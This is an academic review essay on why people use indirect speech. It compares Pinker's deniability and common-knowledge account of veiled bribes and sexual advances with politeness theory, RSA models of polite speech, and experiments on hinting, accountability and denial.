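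That defence supports only part of the claim. Outsiders were less sure of a hint than of an open proposition, so hinting gave the speaker some protection against outsiders. But the results contradict the prediction that a hint becomes easier to deny as it passes from person to person. The experiment was also a weak test of gossip, because the officer in the bribe story repeats the driver's exact words to one colleague the next day, so nobody can garble them.

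### Doubt about what the other knows

Pinker suspects that common knowledge is the deepest reason people accept hints they can see through. One of his examples is an unkind remark about you in an email you were not supposed to see. If nobody knows you saw it, you can let it pass. If the sender accidentally copies you in and everyone realises it, the same words hurt more and are harder to ignore. A refused sexual overture works similarly, he argues. Two people who each privately know about the refusal can pretend nothing happened until it becomes common knowledge.

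The hearer can benefit from the pretence too. An open proposition forces her to respond, and perhaps to punish a friend or colleague she would rather keep. Lee and Pinker suggest that people who dislike a proposal therefore wait for a nearly explicit request before they object. If so, unwilling hearers would generally need more certainty than willing ones, even when nobody risks a false arrest or a lost customer.

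A hint can prevent common knowledge because doubts accumulate from one step to the next. Suppose each of these four steps is 90 per cent certain, given the ones before it: the driver was offering a bribe, the officer understood him, the driver knows the officer understood, and the officer knows the driver knows. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

| Certainty at each level | After 1 level | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 |
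|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |

The middle row is a problem for the theory. If a hint is as transparent as the students thought and the doubt stays at one per cent per level, it takes 69 levels for the combined certainty to fall below one half, and nobody reasons through that many. For a transparent hint to leave much doubt within a few levels, people must be less sure of each other's thoughts than of what the hint means. Pinker suggests why they might be. A woman may recognise an advance partly from what other women have told her about the man. He doesn't know what she has heard, so he can only guess what an ordinary person would infer from his invitation.

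In the experiment, students judged how certain a character would be at one level, assuming that the earlier levels held, and Lee and Pinker multiplied the answers. For the open bribe, certainty stayed close to 100 per cent even at the deepest level, where the officer considers whether the driver realises that the officer knows his refusal was understood. For the hints, certainty fell with each level, and it fell faster when the hint was vaguer.

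Multiplying by 100 per cent or less can never raise certainty, so any doubt at a deeper level had to lower the curve. It is more informative that students reported almost no such doubt about the open bribe. Lee and Pinker argue that if only confusion over long questions had caused the decline for hints, certainty about the open bribe would have declined too. But the students may not have worked through the levels for the open bribe. They could have felt that everything was in the open and answered "100 per cent" each time.

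### Loudspeakers and messengers

Later experiments tested whether common knowledge changes people's choices. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. More people chose to work with the partner when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger had carried the information or each had learned it privately. The study included four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) reviewed this work and concluded that people are highly sensitive to the distinction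 between common knowledge and lesser kinds of shared knowledge.

If social relationships are also coordination games, a blunt proposition could affect a friendship the way the loudspeaker affected the partners' choice of work. But the partners in the 2014 study were deciding about profits, with no friendship at stake and nothing they wanted to leave unsaid.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) found people less sensitive to the difference between shared and common knowledge. In its two-person game, the fact that players needed for safe coordination could never become common knowledge. Players tried to coordinate anyway, even when they had only a level or two of knowledge about what the other knew and faced heavy penalties for failure. The two studies are compatible, since a public announcement can encourage coordination even if some people attempt it without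 one. But this result complicates the theory of hints, because two people who exchange a knowing look after a veiled proposition may already behave as though it had been made openly.

### Do people represent nested beliefs at all?

Few people can follow a sentence about what Sally knows that Edward knows that Sally knows. *Human and nonhuman norms*, a paper on how norms arise, describes such reasoning as demanding even for adults and concludes that it may be a relatively rare way to establish a norm. If people also seldom reason this way in conversation, the multiplication of doubts may not describe how they actually think.

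De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) acknowledge in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that the coordination experiments don't answer this objection. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about other corals, and a public signal might likewise prompt people to coordinate without thinking about anyone's beliefs. The researchers therefore asked people directly what they thought others believed.

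In the first study, 60 participants read stories about Edward and Sally. In one version of the first story, the two are talking in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Sally's roommate phones to tell her that Edward saw a car crash, but Edward doesn't know about the call. Participants rated how confident they were that Edward had various thoughts, on a scale up to 100. When the event was public, as in the garden version, their average confidence was 87.7 for a thought about the event itself, 76.2 for a belief with two levels of nesting, 74.1 for four levels and 72.5 for six.

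Most of the fall in confidence comes at the first step. If each further pair of levels had reduced it by the same proportion, the last two figures would have been about 66 and 58. This pattern is more consistent with people noticing that an event is public, and inferring the deeper beliefs from that, than with people adding up doubts level by level.

The researchers also showed participants a sentence with 18 levels of nesting, too many for anyone to be expected to follow. They asked which of three commentators participants agreed with: one who thought such a belief was justified however many levels it had, one who thought it was unjustified, and one who thought there was no way to know. For public events, 63.3 per cent agreed with the first, compared with 23.3 per cent when only one character knew about the other. A second study showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who notice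 spilled coffee. The corresponding figures were 89.5 per cent when the guards could see each other and 17.5 per cent when neither knew the other had seen the spill.

So people can recognise common knowledge without holding an endless list of beliefs in mind. This answers the objection for open speech, which resembles the crash in the garden. For hints, which neither study included, the question becomes whether both people perceive the hint as a public event, rather than how many levels of doubt remain.

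People also attributed nested beliefs to others without good grounds, which should worry someone who relies on hinting. In the second study, participants gave nested beliefs an average rating of 30 to 36 even when each guard had seen the spill privately and the ratings should have been at the bottom of the scale. While designing the studies, two of the three researchers made a similar mistake, assuming that one-sided knowledge justified two levels of nested belief until the third noticed the error.

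Another difficulty is that coordination does not require perfect common knowledge. *Beyond unison*, an analysis of group music-making, summarises formal work on a weaker condition, common *p*-belief. An event meets this condition if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on. When *p* is close to 1, people can coordinate roughly as they would with common knowledge. Each level has to reach *p* separately, so small doubts do not accumulate as they do in the multiplication above. A hint that is 99 per cent clear at every level should have almost the same effect as an open proposition.

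Defenders of the theory could reply that doubts become much larger at deeper levels, or that people treat plain words as a dividing line however obvious the hint is. The second reply seems more plausible for an invitation as familiar as the one to see the etchings, but it relies more on the argument about certainty and less on common knowledge.

### Hints between people with nothing to hide

The linguist Marina Terkourafi objected that some hints draw attention to what two people share. In her example, a mother tells her adult daughter, "The baby is going to the other room." Both know that a baby can get into trouble, so the hint is enough to send the daughter after it, and Terkourafi says it also highlights that shared knowledge.

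Pinker (2011), in *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation*, replies that the mother's remark may not be a hint, since she might just be telling her daughter something she didn't know. If it is a hint, he thinks the mother is avoiding an order because it would treat her grown daughter as a child. Similarly, he argues that when a boss hints, both sides know who is in charge, but the hint keeps this from becoming common knowledge, so they can carry on as if they were equals. Pinker accepts that indirect speech can have several functions, and he proposes comparing cultures in which parents do and do not keep authority over their adult children. He reports no such comparison, so his account of the mother and daughter remains a conjecture.

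### Whether common knowledge forces a change

In his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, Pinker restates the theory of hints in its broadest form. Unlike euphemisms, blunt statements create common knowledge, which is what confirms or ends a social relationship. He applies the same idea to political power, financial bubbles, laughter, tears, anonymous donations and long goodbyes. A review of the book, *Steven Pinker on the games people play*, quotes his claim that "social relationships are coordination games", which people solve through common knowledge and options that stand out to everyone.

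Suppose that Lisa has turned down Michael's advance, and each must now decide whether to carry on as friends or withdraw. Each gains 2 if both carry on, 1 if both withdraw, and nothing if only one withdraws. Each therefore does better to carry on whenever the other is more than one-third likely to do so. This makes carrying on together an equilibrium, even if Michael asked plainly and his request is common knowledge. In this game, common knowledge can help them withdraw at the same time, but it doesn't make them do so.

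Lee and Pinker make a stronger claim, that people cannot ignore what is common knowledge without giving up their claim to be rational and honest. This adds a penalty for carrying on. If the penalty were between 1 and 2, they would be better off withdrawing together than carrying on together, but neither would gain by withdrawing alone, so carrying on would remain an equilibrium. Each would withdraw whatever the other did only if the penalty were above 2. Nobody has measured the penalty, and some friendships do survive a blunt proposition.

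A shared expectation could produce the same result without any such drawback. In an interview with Persuasion, Pinker said that people without literal common knowledge often coordinate on something that stands out. If Michael and Lisa both expect an explicit proposition to change a friendship, each has reason to withdraw after one is made, because each expects the other to. A hint would then protect the friendship even if both were certain what it meant.

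## Politeness as a rival explanation of indirect speech

An older explanation is that people hint to be polite. A plain request pressures the hearer to answer, but she can ignore a hint without having to refuse. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed this idea into a general theory in *Politeness* (1987). Their theory applies even when the hearer is friendly and the speaker has nothing to hide.

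The theory starts from "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the approval and autonomy that a person can claim in company. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Criticism mainly threatens positive face, while a request threatens negative face because it claims some of the hearer's time or freedom. Speakers soften these threats with positive politeness, such as compliments and friendly forms of address, or with negative politeness, such as apologies, hedges and questions in place of orders.

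How much softening a request needs depends on three things, which the theory adds together:

Face threat = social distance + hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

As the total rises, the speaker should move from blunt speech to positive politeness, then to negative politeness, and finally to an off-record hint, which spares the hearer more than anything except saying nothing. An employee might tell a friend to lend a hand, apologise at length before asking a manager, and only sigh about the deadline in front of the chief executive. Deniability matters in this theory too, because a hint is considerate only if the speaker can deny having asked for anything. But the purpose of deniability here is to spare the hearer, whereas the driver who hints at a bribe wants to avoid arrest.

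Herbert Clark's *Using Language* (1996) also treats conversation as cooperation and compares it to waltzing or paddling a canoe together. In Clark's account, speaker and hearer try to keep a fair balance between what each gives and gets. When Alan offers Barbara a glass of sherry, he risks getting nothing in return and she risks being unable to return the favor. She can restore the balance by saying "Yes please", which defers to him, or "That'd be lovely", which flatters him.

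Lee and Pinker object that fairness alone cannot explain this exchange. If Barbara offered to pay for the sherry, the exchange would be fair, but she would cause the same embarrassment as the dinner guest who takes out his wallet. Clark does accept that people can settle such debts in words, but a theory of equity still has to explain why thanks are acceptable and cash is not.

### Favours, bribes, threats and seductions

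Lee and Pinker cite earlier studies that cast doubt on the idea that hints are the most polite way to ask. People in these studies often rated hints as less polite than deferential requests, and sometimes as rude. For example, "Didn't I already ask you to empty the dishwasher?" is indirect but inconsiderate.

To separate politeness from deniability, Lee and Pinker paid 114 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk $5 each to complete a questionnaire. Participants read about a new employee at a finance firm who needed a colleague's help with a statistical analysis. The story's eight versions varied whether the colleague was another newcomer or a supervisor, whether the colleague was a former roommate or a near stranger, and whether the work would take 10 to 15 minutes or more than three hours. Participants also read about a man who wanted sex at the end of a date, a driver who wanted to bribe a police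 officer, and a professor who threatened a student's scholarship to make her work in his laboratory.

For each story, participants rated five wordings from 1 to 7 for how likely the speaker was to use them, then chose the one closest to what he would really say. In the favour story, the wordings were a blunt "Please help me out with this analysis", a chummy appeal from "one workaholic to another", an apologetic request, and two hints, one complimenting the colleague's background and the other complaining about missing the deadline.

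When power, distance and imposition were all low, the blunt request had an average rating of 4.5 and the apologetic one 4.6. Adding Lee and Pinker's estimated effects for the three factors gives approximate ratings for the version where all three were high. The apologetic request rises to 5.4 and the blunt one falls to 3.0, as politeness theory predicts. But the compliment reaches only 4.0, and the complaint falls from 3.7 to 2.7. The apologetic request was the most popular choice in all eight versions, with 34 to 60 per cent of the votes.

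People preferred hints in the other three stories, although only the bribe threatened face more overall than the most demanding favour, and only slightly. The table gives the average rating for each factor, from 1 to 5. The favour ratings are for its most demanding version, and the last two columns give the range across all eight versions.

| Request | Power | Distance | Imposition | "Don't know" for imposition | Chose a hint |
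|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.14 | 2–8% | 21–34% |
| Bribe | 4.68 | 4.49 | 4.08 | 12% | 58% |
| Threat | 3.89 | 2.92 | 3.60 | 19% | 86% |
| Seduction | 1.73 | 2.64 | 4.49 | 48% | 91% |

Of these three, the seduction produced the most hints and the bribe the fewest. This is the reverse of what we would expect if face threat explained hinting, since the seduction's total rating was 8.9 and the bribe's was 13.3. Lee and Pinker think the difference shows up in the "don't know" answers. A favour always imposes on the colleague, but a sexual proposition may be welcome or deeply unwelcome, so participants could not say how much it imposed on a woman whose wishes they did not know.

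This is strong evidence that the three factors are not enough to explain hints, but weaker evidence that uncertainty about the hearer is the missing factor, because the stories also differ in other ways. For example, bribery is a crime, and a driver might want to disguise it even from an officer he knew to be corrupt. The experiment also used only two hints for each request. A compliment that never mentions help may simply be a poor way to ask for it, though participants could reword their choice.

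The results did partly support politeness theory. Asking for three hours instead of 15 minutes raised the ratings of both hints by about a quarter of a point (*p* < .01), while the rise for the apologetic request was not significant. A much larger favour might have made hints more popular than apologetic requests.

Lee and Pinker's experiment with corrupt and honest officers is a better test of uncertainty, because it varied the share of honest officers while the request stayed a bribe. All four wordings began with "I'm very sorry, officer", so the students could choose how openly to offer the bribe without dropping the apology. Politeness theory does not predict their shift to vaguer wordings as honest officers became more common, though it could help explain why many stayed vague when every officer was corrupt.

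### Terkourafi's criticisms and Soltys's experiments

Pinker presents his theory as a supplement to politeness theory, which he says assumes that people in conversation always cooperate. In her exchange with him, Marina Terkourafi distinguished locutionary cooperation, in which people help each other understand what is said, from perlocutionary cooperation, in which they help bring about the effect the speaker wants. An honest police officer who recognises a veiled bribe and writes the ticket anyway has cooperated only in understanding it. Pinker welcomes the distinction and agrees that even indirect speech requires some cooperation, since people who didn't cooperate at all would stop talking.

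Terkourafi and Pinker disagree about whether hints need a special explanation. Terkourafi gives the example of a mother who tells her daughter that the baby is going to the other room, and argues that the mother doesn't need to be direct because the hint is enough. Pinker replies that this reverses the problem, because hinting is less efficient than being direct and therefore needs explaining.

His argument fits the driver's case better than the mother's. Her remark is about as short as an order to follow the baby, and it also tells the daughter where the baby is going. When two people share enough background, a hint can be the efficient choice, and we need neither politeness nor deniability to explain it. Terkourafi also claims that such a hint emphasises how close the two women are, but this is harder to support because, as Pinker points out, their closeness was never in doubt.

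Soltys, Terkourafi and Katsos (2014) compared politeness theory with the strategic speaker theory in an analytical review, *Disentangling politeness theory and the strategic speaker approach*. They added immediacy and intimacy as motives for hinting and ended by suggesting experiments. Soltys's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *'Coffee is not coffee at twelve o'clock at night'*, tested both theories and accounts based on intimacy. Native English speakers produced their own wordings in some experiments and judged wordings in others.

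None of the three theories came out unscathed:

- Participants' intuitions about the role of politeness in hinting did not match the way they used hints themselves.
- They hinted often in some of the situations where the strategic speaker theory expects it, and hardly at all in others.
- They added polite phrases to their strategic hints.
- They tended to avoid hints that relied on intimacy.

The mismatch between intuition and use is also a reason for caution about Lee and Pinker's method, since they asked people to judge what a character would say. The result for intimacy counts against Terkourafi's proposal, but people in an experiment may find it hard to imagine the shared history that makes a mother's hint work. Soltys concluded in favour of a "moderate" strategic speaker theory that allows for polite phrases alongside hints. The driver's remark shows why speakers combine the two, since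 the apology acknowledges the officer's authority and the vague wording protects the driver if the officer is honest.

The theories still make different predictions when circumstances change. If the driver learns that the officer is corrupt, the basic strategic theory predicts an open offer, while politeness theory predicts no change, because the officer is still just as powerful and just as much a stranger. If an employee needs a colleague to work a whole weekend and knows the colleague will find it a burden, politeness theory predicts a hint, while the strategic theory predicts a plain request with a longer apology.

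### Appearing both honest and kind

Politeness theory leaves open how a speaker weighs a listener's feelings against the truth. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned this into an RSA model. In their example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. She thinks it deserves between zero and three hearts, and Bob has no idea of its quality. Ann chooses the utterance *u* that does best on the following score, although, as in other RSA models, she sometimes picks a lower-scoring one:

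U(*u*) = *w*₁ × ln L₁(*m* | *u*) + *w*₂ × E[V(*m*) | *u*] + *w*₃ × ln L₁(φ | *u*) − C(*u*)

The first term rewards Ann for leading Bob to the true quality of the poem, *m*. The second rewards her for making him feel good, and rises with the number of hearts he expects after hearing her. The third concerns how she looks to Bob, who tries to work out how much she cares about honesty and how much about kindness; φ is the balance she wants him to see. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each goal matters, and C(*u*) penalises longer wordings.

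Suppose the poem deserves no hearts. In the table, the figures for Bob's beliefs are invented, each goal has a weight of 1, and longer wordings carry no penalty.

| Ann's answer | Bob's belief in 0 hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob's belief that Ann values both goals | Score without appearance | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 90% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 20% | 1.3 | 50% | −0.3 | −1.0 |
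| "It was amazing" | 5% | 2.5 | 10% | −0.5 | −2.8 |

If Ann only wanted to inform Bob and please him, the blunt truth would be her best choice here. "It wasn't terrible" becomes the best choice once she also cares about how she comes across. Bob would take "terrible" as a sign that she didn't care about his feelings, and he might dismiss "amazing" as flattery. The vague answer could come from someone trying to be both honest and kind.

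Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say about a poem if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose "It was" or "It wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". For bad poems, they chose "wasn't" more often when Ann had both goals than when she had only one. The full model explained 97 per cent of the variation in their answers and a model without kindness explained 96 per cent, but a test that penalises needless flexibility favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for answers such as "It wasn't terrible" when Ann had both goals and the poem deserved no hearts.

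The researchers never mentioned to participants how Ann would come across, so the importance of this concern in the model is a real finding. But they told participants whether she wanted to be honest or kind, so the experiment does not show how much people care about honesty or kindness when no goal is specified.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that most polite speech can be explained without a separate notion of plausible deniability, since people are often most careful with friends. They expect deniability to matter more when speaker and listener have a genuine conflict. Ann's "It wasn't terrible" is also a different kind of indirect speech from a veiled bribe, because her answer is vague about the quality of the poem, while the driver wants a corrupt officer to recognise one particular offer.

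### Hiding an opinion from someone who may disagree

In the poem example, Ann knows that praise will please Bob. Someone who is delighted by an election result cannot assume that calling it "amazing" will please a colleague, and may call it "interesting" until the colleague's view becomes clear. Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, built an RSA model for such cases. It replaces the reward for kindness with a penalty for expressing an opinion far from the listener's:

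U(*u*) = −γ × Div(speaker's opinion, *u*) − (1 − γ) × E[Div(listener's opinion, *u*)]

Div measures the difference between an opinion and the one the words literally express. Both opinions are probability distributions on a scale from negative to positive, so they can differ in position and in firmness. The weight γ sets how much the speaker cares about expressing her own view, and E averages over the opinions the listener might hold.

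The listener can use the same model to work out what a cautious speaker thinks. In a simulation with γ at 0.8, Alex says the election results are "amazing" and Bo replies that they are "rather bad". The model gives a 42 per cent chance that Bo's opinion is strongly negative. If Alex had called the results "terrible", the model would give a chance of only 16 per cent for the same reply, because Bo would have had little reason to tone down a strongly negative view. Judgements followed the same pattern in an experiment with 274 people, who read a more negative opinion into the second speaker's reply when the first speaker's statement was more positive.

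In another experiment, Achimova and colleagues asked 91 people to choose words for a speaker whose opinion matched or opposed the listener's. When the speaker wanted to avoid conflict, participants chose toned-down wordings more often if the opinions clashed. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval ran from 1 to 68 percentage points when the speaker also wanted to share her opinion.

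Contrary to one prediction, participants did not tone down their words more when avoiding conflict was the only goal than when the speaker also wanted to share her opinion. Achimova and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to stop being informative. Under the model, a speaker who cares only about agreement should echo the listener. But participants expressed a view opposite to the speaker's own in only 5 per cent of all trials. Even if all of those trials fell in the one condition where echoing would be best, participants echoed the listener less than a third of the time in that condition.

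### Beliefs, penalties and proof

In the bribe model, the driver's costs depend on what the officer does, which depends on what the officer can prove. In the poem model, Ann's score depends on what Bob believes about his poem and about her, and whether he could prove what she meant doesn't affect it. The alignment model measures how far the speaker's words are from each person's opinion. A hint protects the driver because the officer can understand it without being able to act on it, and neither of these social models includes that distinction.

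The alignment model also has a different reason for vagueness. In a simplified version, opinions lie on a line from 0 to 1, the speaker is at 1, the listener is at 0, and disagreement costs the square of the distance. If the speaker expresses an opinion at *x*, her cost is:

γ(1 − *x*)² + (1 − γ)*x*²

This is lowest at *x* = γ, so with γ at 0.8 she tones her opinion down from 1 to 0.8. She compromises because, with squaring, one large disagreement counts for more than two small ones. If the penalty rose in proportion to distance, she would do best to state her own opinion plainly. Achimova and colleagues tried several measures of disagreement in the full model, and all except Earth Mover's distance gave similar predictions. That measure rises in proportion when an opinion shifts along the scale. The driver can gain from vagueness only if the two kinds of officer respond differently to it,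 while the speaker with an unpopular opinion needs only a listener who dislikes large disagreements.

If the listener is equally likely to be at 0 or at 1, the best choice in this simplified version is 0.9. The speaker is therefore more open when she is unsure of the listener than when she knows that he disagrees. The driver, with the costs used earlier, behaves differently:

| What the speaker knows | Driver with a bribe | Speaker with an opinion |
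|---|---|---|
| The hearer is on her or his side | Open offer | Plain opinion |
| The hearer could be on either side | Hint | Slightly toned-down opinion |
| The hearer is opposed | Silence | More toned-down opinion |

In the alignment model, the speaker cannot stay silent, which accounts for part of the difference in the last row. Achimova and colleagues also told participants the listener's opinion before they chose their words, so the results show how people speak to someone they know disagrees, but not whether uncertainty alone makes people hide what they think.

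## How speakers and hearers treat veiled proposals in experiments

Most experiments on veiled proposals ask people to imagine a conversation and judge what they or a character would do. In *What happens in vagueness*, Massenkoff and colleagues (2025) instead had people arrange illicit deals in an economic game. One player, the schemer, sends a message to another, the accomplice. If the two coordinate, they can take money from a third player, the mark. Sometimes a cop is watching.

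Schemers were more likely to send a vague message provided by the experimenters, "Some things are better left unsaid," when the cop was watching, and it usually recruited the accomplice. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages. These were also vaguer when the cop was watching, and they recruited accomplices effectively.

Vagueness helps the schemer only if the accomplice understands the message and the cop is less willing to punish it than an explicit one. In an invented example, a successful theft is worth $10 to the schemer, and the cop can fine him $20 for the message whether or not the accomplice joins.

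| Message | Accomplice joins | Average gain without a cop | Cop imposes the fine | Average gain with a cop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | $9 | 60% | −$3 |
| Vague | 70% | $7 | 20% | $3 |
| None | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 |

The schemer should speak plainly when there is no cop, because the vague message loses some accomplices. With a cop, the vague message is best, but if the cop imposed a fine for it more than 35 per cent of the time, the schemer would do better to send nothing. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the game for language models, reports that vague messages in the human version reduced punishment while preserving coordination.

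Politeness theory has trouble explaining why the cop's presence made schemers vaguer. The accomplice is no more powerful or socially distant when a cop is watching, and the schemer is asking him for the same thing. The strategic speaker theory predicts the change because plain speech has become riskier.

The schemer's problem is still simpler than the driver's, because he knows which listener to recruit and which to get past. The game also makes the hint easy to understand. "Some things are better left unsaid" mentions neither money nor the mark, but a schemer in this game has little else to propose. A cop who knows the rules could work that out too, and may let the message pass despite understanding it.

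### Hints and the speaker's conscience

Being watched may also make people uneasy about proposing a theft in plain words, whatever the risk of a fine. There is evidence from a related setting that people use vagueness to protect their conscience as well as their reputation. In *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) separated people's aversion to lying from their aversion to appearing dishonest. Their participants used vague messages to stay consistent with the truth while taking advantage of the imprecision. Such a speaker hopes to mislead the listener, whereas the driver hopes a corrupt officer will understand him, but both can tell themselves that they have said nothing wrong.

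In *An Indecent Proposal*, Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) tested whether hinting makes unethical proposals seem more acceptable. In their first study, 155 people read four stories in which either they or a stranger made such a proposal. To bribe a maitre d', for example, the speaker could ask "any chance I can pay you to get seated early?" or hint with "any chance we can get some great service tonight?" Participants rated how likely the speaker was to use each wording, how likely the speaker was to escape the consequences if caught, and how morally permissible the action was.

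Participants thought speakers were more likely to hint, could escape accountability more easily by hinting, and were acting more permissibly. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, the share of variation that the wording explains after setting aside the other factors. For the last column, Chakroff and colleagues also controlled for how confident participants were that the words conveyed the proposal.

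| Rating | Effect of hinting | Effect after allowing for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of saying it | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Escaping accountability | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Moral permissibility | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Chakroff and colleagues emphasise that all three effects remained statistically significant, but they were also far smaller, which suggests that much of the hint's advantage came from doubt about whether it was a bribe. The two columns are not strictly comparable, but the maitre d' example supports this interpretation, since an honest diner might well ask for great service. The strategic theory predicts this result for accountability, because doubt protects the speaker. When rating permissibility, however, some participants may have been judging a milder act.

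Participants' ratings of how likely they were to make a proposal themselves were better predicted by how permissible they found it (a coefficient of 0.62) than by accountability (0.20). When they rated how likely a stranger was to make it, accountability was the better predictor (0.38, compared with 0.24 for permissibility). So people seem to think that others hint to avoid trouble, but that they themselves hint because it feels less wrong. However, these are correlations between answers given in one sitting, and people may rate a proposal as permissible because they can imagine making it.

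The second study used descriptions of misdeeds rather than proposals. Its 118 participants read about acts such as glancing at another student's test and changing some answers. The question then described the act as either cheating on the test or "checking" one's answers. Participants judged the act more permissible under the softer description, with an effect of 0.19. They also said that people would be more likely to do it, but this effect was only 0.036 (*p* = .04). Deniability cannot explain the effect on moral judgement, because the softer wording could not protect anyone from an accusation. However, "checking" is a euphemism rather than an off-record hint, and it had little effect on what participants said they or others would do.

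Concern for one's conscience could explain why Lee and Pinker's students often stayed vague even when every officer was corrupt. Such a driver has nobody to deny the offer to, but he may still prefer not to hear himself offer a bribe. But this motive alone would make schemers in the money game equally vague with and without a cop. It can explain the difference only if the cop's presence reminds them that they are doing wrong.

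### What people hold a speaker to

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) found that listeners held speakers less accountable for implying something false than for saying it, as we would expect if hinting protects speakers. Whether speakers implied or said it affected trust somewhat more than blame.

Speakers got no such protection when the false claim was a presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted. A driver who asks "How much do you usually take?" presupposes that the officer takes bribes. These results suggest that he would be about as responsible for that claim as if he had stated it.

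Implied meanings also differ in how closely they are tied to the words. "They got married and had a child" suggests that the marriage came first, because listeners often take "and" to mean "and then". Linguists call this a pragmatic enrichment. The speaker can cancel it, but it is closer to the words used than the driver's offer is to his remark about taking care of things. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) found that false enrichments damaged a speaker's reputation more than false implicatures. Bonalumi and colleagues (2020) similarly found that people thought a speaker had broken a promise conveyed by enrichment, but not one conveyed by implicature.

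The result for promises suggests that hinting has a drawback for the corrupt officer. If the driver hints at $50 and later hands over $20, the officer has weak grounds for complaint, even in the driver's view. The officer should therefore want to receive the money, or at least see it, before he tears up the ticket.

Researchers disagree about whether a false implicature is a lie. Participants in Weissman and Terkourafi (2019) consistently said it was not. But Wiegmann (2022) reused the same examples and found that people considered many of them lies once the speaker's intention to convey the false message was made obvious. Reins and Wiegmann (2021) also found that people mostly judged false implicatures to be lies, though less often than false enrichments. These results suggest that indirect wording protects speakers mainly while their intention is in doubt.

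Deniability also depends on how strongly the speaker conveys a meaning. The driver strongly conveys that he would pay to avoid the ticket, because his remark has little point otherwise. He conveys only weakly that he thinks this officer is corrupt, since he may just be trying his luck. Sternau and colleagues (2015) found that people considered strong implicatures harder to deny than weak ones, and enrichments harder to deny than either. If so, the driver could deny suggesting that the officer is corrupt more easily than he could deny offering a bribe.

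This evidence may not apply to bribes. Someone who believes a false statement or relies on a broken promise objects to being misled. An honest officer who recognises a veiled bribe has learned something true about the driver, and he objects to the offer itself. People could therefore excuse speakers for misleading implicatures and still condemn a hinted bribe as severely as an open one.

### What the speaker seems to know

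A hint's meaning also depends on what the hearer thinks the speaker knows. Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, gave participants eight short passages that ended with a possible request, such as "It's cold in here". Each passage mentioned an obstacle to the request, such as a broken heater. Participants always knew about the obstacle, but only one version of each passage had the speaker present when it came up. Participants then chose whether the remark was a request or just a literal comment.

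If the speaker knows that the heater is broken, "It's cold in here" is more likely to be a complaint. Trott and Bergen found that participants' interpretations shifted according to what the speaker could be expected to know. In a second experiment, how much participants relied on this information varied with how well they reasoned about other people's minds. A third experiment confirmed both results with other measures of how people understood the remark.

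The same reasoning affects a driver's denial, such as a claim that he thought motorists could pay fines at the roadside. An officer might believe this claim from a tourist on his first visit, but probably not from a local taxi driver who has paid several fines by post, because the officer has different evidence about what each man knew. Officers also differ in how well they use such evidence, which is one reason to expect their chance of acting on a hint to rise gradually rather than jump at a sharp threshold.

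Hearers don't always account for what other people know. In earlier experiments that Trott and Bergen review, people who could reliably tell whether a remark was sarcastic made more mistakes when predicting how someone without their information would interpret it. This could explain why Lee and Pinker's students expected Lisa's friend to be surer than Lisa of what Michael's hint meant. The students had read the whole story and may have assumed that the hint would be as clear to an outsider as it was to them.

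A speaker can overestimate how obvious his hint is. He may think a bystander will see through it when the bystander has noticed nothing, or expect a partner to understand it when the partner lacks the necessary background.

### What happens when a speaker denies it

Few experiments show participants a speaker who denies what he seemed to mean. One exception gave 507 people a story in which a listener took a remark to mean something that turned out to be false. In some versions, the speaker had a motive to mislead her. In some, she also confronted the speaker, who replied that he had meant something else. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they would blame the speaker for misleading them if they were the listener.

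A speaker's motive to mislead multiplied the odds of a higher blame rating by 1.86 (95 per cent interval 1.19 to 2.91). The denial had no detectable effect on blame, whether or not the speaker had such a motive.

This looks bad for anyone who plans to rely on a denial, but there are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. A listener can believe the denial and still blame the speaker for choosing misleading words. Discovering that the message was false may also have already made her wonder whether the speaker had meant it, so the denial would add little.

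A companion experiment with 752 people supports the second reason. Participants judged what the speaker had meant, and in some versions the listener never learned that her interpretation was false. When participants did learn that it was false, they were more willing to change their interpretation than the researchers had expected, even if the speaker had a motive to deceive. The driver gets no such help if he denies offering a bribe, because the officer is unlikely to discover any fact that shows he never offered one.

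A denial can work in several ways. The hearer may decide that she misunderstood, or she may blame the speaker less. She may also remain certain of what he meant and blame him fully, but conclude that she could not justify an accusation to anyone else. A more basic difficulty with these experiments is that they don't measure this last effect, which matters most to the driver. Her conclusion depends on what she could argue in public, what other people know, and how an unsuccessful accusation would affect her reputation.

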